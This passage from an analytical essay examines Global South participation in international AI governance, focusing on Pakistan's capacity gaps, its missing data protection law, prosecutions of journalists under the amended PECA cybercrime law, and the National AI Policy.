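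The meeting did not adopt binding rules. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports calls for cooperation, human rights protections and practical action, and Guterres spoke of what "any future agreement" should contain. Civil society groups were on the programme, but states created the forum and some activists needed outside money to attend. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* offered support to experts from the Global South, so a German foundation helped decide who could come.

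Much of the agenda is still open. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. In November 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) described new co-chairs shaping the plan for that meeting. In 2027 the UN will also review its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Schoemaker warns that a little-noticed decision about the review's scope could settle how much say poorer countries get. After Geneva, developing nations still wanted a greater role in shaping the rules, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story from late September.

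### Seats without power

One objection to Dad's argument is that giving the Global South more seats will change little while a few companies and states control the technology. A UN forum can invite every country and still be unable to make an AI developer delay a model or hire Urdu-speaking testers. Dad accepts part of this objection in her complaint about guests, where she distinguishes attending from influencing the result.

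The best reply is the EU's own example, though Dad doesn't put it this way. American and Chinese companies own most of the largest platforms, yet the EU can regulate them because they want its customers and must obey its courts. Pakistan can't do this alone, but activists can try to use Europe's power. Nadim Nashif of 7amleh told Jahangir that a presence in Brussels would help the partners hold companies accountable under the DSA and explore lawsuits under EU law, because "We don't have access to these regulatory tools in our regions." European courts can enforce only the protections that European law provides, but the example suggests that a right to complain or sue may be more useful than another seat on a panel.

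Timing is another reason to want a seat even without much power. Schoemaker argues that early advantages compound, and that the first standard may win over a better one. A country that waits until it has its own AI industry may find that others have already set the rules.

### Different interests within the Global South

The Global South does not have one position on AI or platforms. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and China have aligned their digital policy around state sovereignty. Many activists instead want more outside scrutiny of what their states do online. In July 2026, Pakistan and Russia were among the countries that signed the founding agreement of WAICO, an AI cooperation organisation that China proposed. *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (Khalid, 2026) presents this as the Global South claiming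 its digital sovereignty, but many lists of the Global South leave Russia out. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) points to a rivalry that could divide these countries further.

Neighbouring countries also disagree. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, the Foundation and a network-monitoring group found at least 12 news websites blocked in India and 8 Indian outlets blocked in Pakistan. The two governments would probably disagree on who should decide what counts as wartime disinformation.

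Dad answered a version of this objection when she told Jahangir that the House's members shared a commitment to "direct participation and meaningful representation rather than any single policy issue", and that their diversity was an asset. This works as a defence of the principle, because people can have an equal claim to a say without wanting the same thing. But it doesn't settle who should fill a limited number of seats when they disagree, and an organiser can always choose the representative whose views are most convenient.

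### Speed and dilution

Wider participation can also slow rules down or weaken them. Delay is a problem when AI is changing faster than the law, and nearly two years passed between the advisory body's final report in September 2024 and the first Global Dialogue, which produced no binding rules. UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus, and negotiators who need everyone's agreement may have to soften a text to get it.

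Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* offers a partial answer by arguing for many forums working in parallel, so that one failure does not stop the rest. A small group could then write technical tests while a UN forum debates wider principles. But rich states can send experts to every forum and poorer ones often can't, so this could bring back the exclusion that the advisory body counted. Small groups don't guarantee strong rules either, since most of the seven initiatives in that count were voluntary.

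Dad comes closest to addressing the problem in her foreword to Jawad's report, where she says that AI governance without diverse voices "is not governance at all". She rejects the trade-off but doesn't show that it can be avoided. Rio's account of Myanmar is a better reply, because it suggests that leaving people out can also cause delays. If European lawmakers had acted on those warnings, they might have dealt with advertising revenue in the DSA and not had to return to it later.

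## Capacity gaps and why a seat for governments is not enough

A government that wins a seat in these forums still needs money, skills and institutions to use it. A shortage of these is called a capacity gap, and Pakistan has three. It lacks technical capacity (computing power, data and internet access), regulatory capacity (expert staff, a data protection law and independent courts) and civic capacity (money and access for rights groups). Investment in technology can close the technical gap without closing the other two.

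### Computing power, data and skills

About 117 million people in Pakistan, a little under half the population, use the internet, according to Nasir's *Deepfakes and Digital Identity*. The government acknowledges its shortage of computing power in the Ministry of IT and Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), where an action plan rates the country's data centres for AI as limited and puts the share of workers with AI skills below 10%.

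Unreliable electricity is another constraint. In comments on a draft data governance policy, Digital Rights Foundation (2026) doubted that Pakistan could store sensitive data within the country, as the draft requires, when industry already suffers power cuts. Many rural offices also still keep records on paper, which leaves little local data for training AI systems.

Pakistan has AI researchers, but money is harder to find. Golra and Khalid, in *Building a robust, resilient digital ecosystem*, count 38 universities with approved AI programmes and credit one national research centre with 37 spin-off companies. In June 2026, Dunya News reported a proposed first-year allocation of Rs185 million for Pakistan's AI ecosystem programme, less than 0.1% of the planned total (*Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme*). On 27 October, a minister still described the programme to the Senate as "upcoming"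 (Radio Pakistan, *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed*, 2026).

A day later the prime minister set a November deadline for projects under a partnership with the Chinese company Alibaba (Geo News, *PM Shehbaz sets November deadline for AI-related projects under Alibaba partnership*, 2026). A foreign partner may be the fastest way to close the technical gap, but it would also leave Pakistan dependent on systems that others designed. Dad's argument starts from that dependence.

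### A missing law and too few experts

The title of Dad's February 2026 conversation with Usama Khilji, director of the digital rights group Bolo Bhi, refers to "Pakistan's Data Gap". Tahaffuz does not explain the phrase in its listing. It could mean a lack of data or a lack of data protection, and Pakistan has both problems.

Pakistan's governments produced drafts of a data protection bill in 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2023, but parliament enacted none of them, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF Submission to OHCHR* (2026), written for the UN human rights office. In July 2026 the country still had no independent authority that could investigate or punish a ministry's data breach. The Digital Rights Foundation also warned that a more centralised register could expose women who have left abusive homes, because people can request information about relatives from offices of the national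 identity database without the relatives' consent.

Regulators also lack experts. *New toy, old system* (Sheikh, 2026) notes that in August 2026 the Pakistan Digital Authority was advertising for an adviser to help set up standards and oversight for AI. Police and courts already use facial recognition, ChatGPT and other AI tools, with no dedicated law and no mandatory training, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Pakistan*.

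Pakistan is better equipped to monitor its citizens than to protect their data. Its telecom regulator has installed a system that lets agencies monitor calls, messages and internet activity, without transparent legal oversight according to the Digital Rights Foundation.

### Money and access for rights groups

Dad told Dachwitz in 2025 that, amid "increasing aid cuts", Europeans must champion digital rights work, especially by supporting Global Majority groups. She gave no figures. Kamran's *AI, Platform Profiteering Through Hate, and the Feminist Reckoning Pakistan Urgently Needs*, written for the Foundation, also lists lack of funding among the pressures on Pakistani activists, along with baseless accusations and "intense scrutiny".

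Foreign money can ease the first of these pressures and make the others worse. A 2023 amendment to Pakistan's Official Secrets Act extended liability for spying to people who work directly or indirectly with a foreign organisation. According to the Digital Rights Foundation, the amendment does not define which kinds of collaboration threaten the state. A rights group with a European donor therefore can't easily tell whether it could be liable.

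### Who watches the watchers

Pakistan's government already speaks about AI at the UN. In September 2026, its deputy prime minister addressed a Security Council briefing on AI and international security (Radio Pakistan, *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI*, 2026). That speech would count as a success if inclusion meant only that more countries took part in these discussions.

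Dad wants more than a seat for governments, which is why she asked Dachwitz, "who is watching the watchers?" She called regulation inevitable because people are exhausted by the unchecked power of platforms. But she also said that "so-called democracies or semi-democracies" in her region are turning autocratic. As a result, she often disagrees with people from places with a stronger rule of law, who have less reason to fear new regulation.

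The clearest case in Pakistan is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 (PECA), the country's main law on online offences. Parliament amended it in January 2025. In an article quoted by Lokmat Times, Khilji called this an "opaque, undemocratic process". A new section, 26-A, makes it a crime to intentionally spread information that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest if the person knows or has reason to believe it is "false or fake". The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of two million rupees. The amendment also provides for a social media authority that can order platforms to remove or block content, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

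### The same ban in two legal systems

Suppose two countries have this offence, and in each a journalist posts that officials are selling senior government jobs. The first country is imaginary and has independent prosecutors and courts. The second is Pakistan, where the journalist Irfan Khan made such a claim about three districts in August 2025. Digital Rights Foundation's *Probing Attacks on Journalists* describes his case and most of the others below.

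1. An official complains. In the first country, a prosecutor asks whether the journalist knew the claim was false, and drops the case if nothing suggests it. In Pakistan, the provincial government complained about Khan to the cybercrime agency, which has wide discretion because PECA does not define "fake".
2. Investigators want to hold the journalist. An independent judge would probably refuse for a single post. In March 2025 Pakistani investigators arrested Farhan Mallick, founder of the media agency Raftar, over allegedly "anti-state" videos, and held him on a four-day remand.
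3. The state sets out its case. An independent court would require proof that the post was false and likely to cause panic. The complaint against another Pakistani journalist, Khalid Jamil, accused him of "mocking, ridiculing, and maligning state institutions", which a person can do without saying anything false.
4. The journalist challenges the law itself. A higher court in the first country could narrow the offence or strike it down. Petitioners in Pakistan have challenged the amendment in three cities and at the Supreme Court, but the authorities were still using section 26-A in mid-2026.

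Other journalists in the first country learn from judgments what they may publish. In Pakistan they learn it from arrests, and some censor themselves.

Dad's distinction is really between legal systems, and some countries in the Global South have independent courts too. The Digital Rights Foundation cites Kenya's High Court, which halted a digital identity scheme in 2021 because the government had not assessed the risks to people's data. Pakistani judges also sometimes rule against the state. In September 2025, one set aside an order blocking 27 YouTube channels, though only because the magistrate lacked jurisdiction, and the telecom regulator remained free to act.

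### Cases under PECA and the government's defence

Other PECA cases concern much smaller matters than national security. In July 2025, a municipal officer in Punjab complained about a journalist who had accused the local council of using poor materials on a road funded by the World Bank. According to the police report, the journalist lacked the technical expertise to judge the materials. In a far more serious case in 2026, a court sentenced the human rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha to a combined 17 years in prison for criticizing state institutions online.

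The total number of PECA cases is harder to interpret. The Digital Rights Foundation, citing Human Rights Watch, reports 689 cases between January and August 2025 and says many targeted journalists. But the Pakistan Press Foundation documented only 34 criminal complaints against journalists under PECA in the 16 months to April 2026, according to Dawn. Even if many complaints went undocumented, journalists are probably a small share of the total. The rest may include the fraud and harassment cases that PECA was meant for, and cases against ordinary people who criticised the government.

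Arab News' *PECA* reported that officials deny using the amended law to censor the press, and the government presents PECA as protection against cybercrime and false information. This defence has some merit. PECA also covers harassment and identity theft, so the women who call the Foundation's helpline need a law like it. While researching emerging technologies, the Foundation also heard that AI-fuelled disinformation had worsened sectarian violence in Kurram, according to The News' *Pakistan's AI policy lacks enforceable safeguards to protect rights* (2026). But a complaint about a road is not incitement, and a state can prosecute incitement to violence without an undefined offence of spreading "fake" information.

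### The National AI Policy

The cabinet approved Pakistan's first AI policy in July 2025. The government promised to train a million people by 2027, set up a national AI fund, and build a computing grid and local language models. The IT minister called the policy "a national commitment" to responsible innovation, according to the Ministry of IT and Telecom's *The Federal Cabinet has officially approved the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2025*. The government's case partly resembles Dad's, in that it wants Pakistan to depend less on imported technology and plans special courses for marginalised women and people with disabilities.

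The policy mentions human rights only twice and never mentions the Constitution, as the researcher Shmyla Khan points out (Khan, in *Digital Governance and the Social Contract*). Counting words is a crude test, because the policy also calls for human oversight, outside audits and a public register of government AI systems. Enforcement is the bigger problem, because the policy places a new AI Directorate under a data protection commission that exists only in the unpassed bill. The directorate would also issue guidance on "fake news", and Dawn's *Governing AI* warned that this could overlap with the work of PECA's social media authority.

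The Digital Rights Foundation made 13 recommendations in its August 2025 review, *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025*. It asked for an AI law modelled on the EU AI Act, a ban on using people's faces or personal data for surveillance without consent, redress for victims of generative AI, and an oversight council independent of the state. It also objected that the ministry had left civil society out of the main consultation.

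Salman (2025), who chaired the policy committee, replied to such suspicions in advance in *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all*, writing that the policy "did not emerge from behind closed doors". The published list of committee members includes officials, academics and people from industry, but no rights organisation. The ministry had the Foundation's comments on a 2023 draft, but the policy does not explain what anyone did with them.

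Progress by late 2026 was patchy. ProPakistani (2026) reported in February that the government had formed the AI Council, the policy's top oversight body. In September, IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of another outlet's report, said the government had not yet established it. The council may formally exist but do little, though neither report confirms this.

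The ministry made some progress on rights in 2026, when it invited public comments on its draft data governance policy. The draft included a register of automated decision systems and a right to have a human review their decisions. The Digital Rights Foundation welcomed both, but noted that the draft's privacy rights depend on the data protection law that parliament has not passed.

### A UN fund and a training network

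In its 2024 report, the UN advisory body proposed a global AI fund to help pay for computing power, data and skills in countries that lack them, and a network of training centres to share expertise with officials and researchers. The UN set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue first. In a submission to the 2026 Dialogue, the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi, was still urging the UN to proceed with the fund. It also asked for dedicated money for both governments and civic groups in the Global Majority.

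If the fund paid only ministries, it could buy chips and train civil servants without helping any rights groups. It could even pay for more facial recognition in police forces that no AI law governs. The training network can teach regulators how an AI system works, but it can't make them independent of the ministers who appoint them.

### Global standards and local context

Dad asks for two things that can conflict. She would welcome companies applying European transparency rules worldwide, but she also told Dachwitz that the right balance lies in "respecting jurisdictions and contextual realities". A Pakistani minister could use that phrase to defend PECA. The AI policy aims in part to preserve the country's "cultural identity" and promote "local narratives", and the Digital Rights Foundation warned that such undefined terms could lead to censorship.

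The same tension appears between the Foundation's advice and Dad's own words. Five months after the Foundation asked for a law modelled on the EU's, Dad said that Pakistan must not "copy-paste Global North regulations" and needed governance "built from the margins", as The News reported. The two positions are compatible if Pakistan borrows the EU's system of stricter duties for riskier uses but decides for itself which uses are risky. Pakistan might then treat an AI tool that makes a woman appear to dance in a bar as riskier than Denmark would.

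Human rights law helps separate these two uses of context. Pakistan has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets a state restrict speech only through a clear law, for listed purposes such as protecting reputations or public order, and only as far as necessary. A rule that makes platforms remove a fake video of a woman protects her reputation, and local context explains why the harm is serious. Section 26-A is probably not clear enough, because nobody can know in advance what counts as "fake". Even if local context shows that a post mocking an institution is hurtful, jailing the critic who wrote it is also hard to call necessary.

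Khan notes that Pakistan's Constitution already protects expression and privacy, so these rights are not simply a foreign import. But the Constitution also allows restrictions on speech for "the glory of Islam" and friendly relations with foreign states, and the Digital Rights Foundation considers the country's restrictions wider than the covenant permits. The covenant itself uses broad terms such as public order and morals, which each government interprets first. UN experts objected to the convictions of Mazari and Chattha but had no power to overturn them. Most of the question of principle is therefore settled in human rights law, but enforcement depends on Pakistani courts and the people who bring cases to them.

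### Whom civil society represents

Many of those people work for rights groups, and nobody elected them. Dad's description of civil society as a "balancing force" suggests a partial answer. Like a newspaper, a group that documents arrests or sues a ministry needs good evidence but no mandate from voters. The Foundation's helpline supplies such evidence, although it receives few reports from places such as Balochistan. But Dad also wants civil society to help shape the rules, which requires a stronger claim to speak for other people. She does not explain where that claim would come from.

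To build one, the Centre for Communication Governance proposes regional citizens' assemblies whose members match the population, reserved places for civil society, and public summaries of how people's input affected the outcome. Assemblies answer the objection best, because their members would resemble the public more closely than the staff of any rights group do. But they cost money, and a government that jails its critics may not let people speak freely in one.

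Pakistan's AI policy gives seats on the AI Council to one civil society expert and one person from citizen advocacy groups, alongside at least 11 officials. It sets out no process for choosing these two, as the Digital Rights Foundation pointed out, so the government could fill both seats with people who rarely disagree with it.
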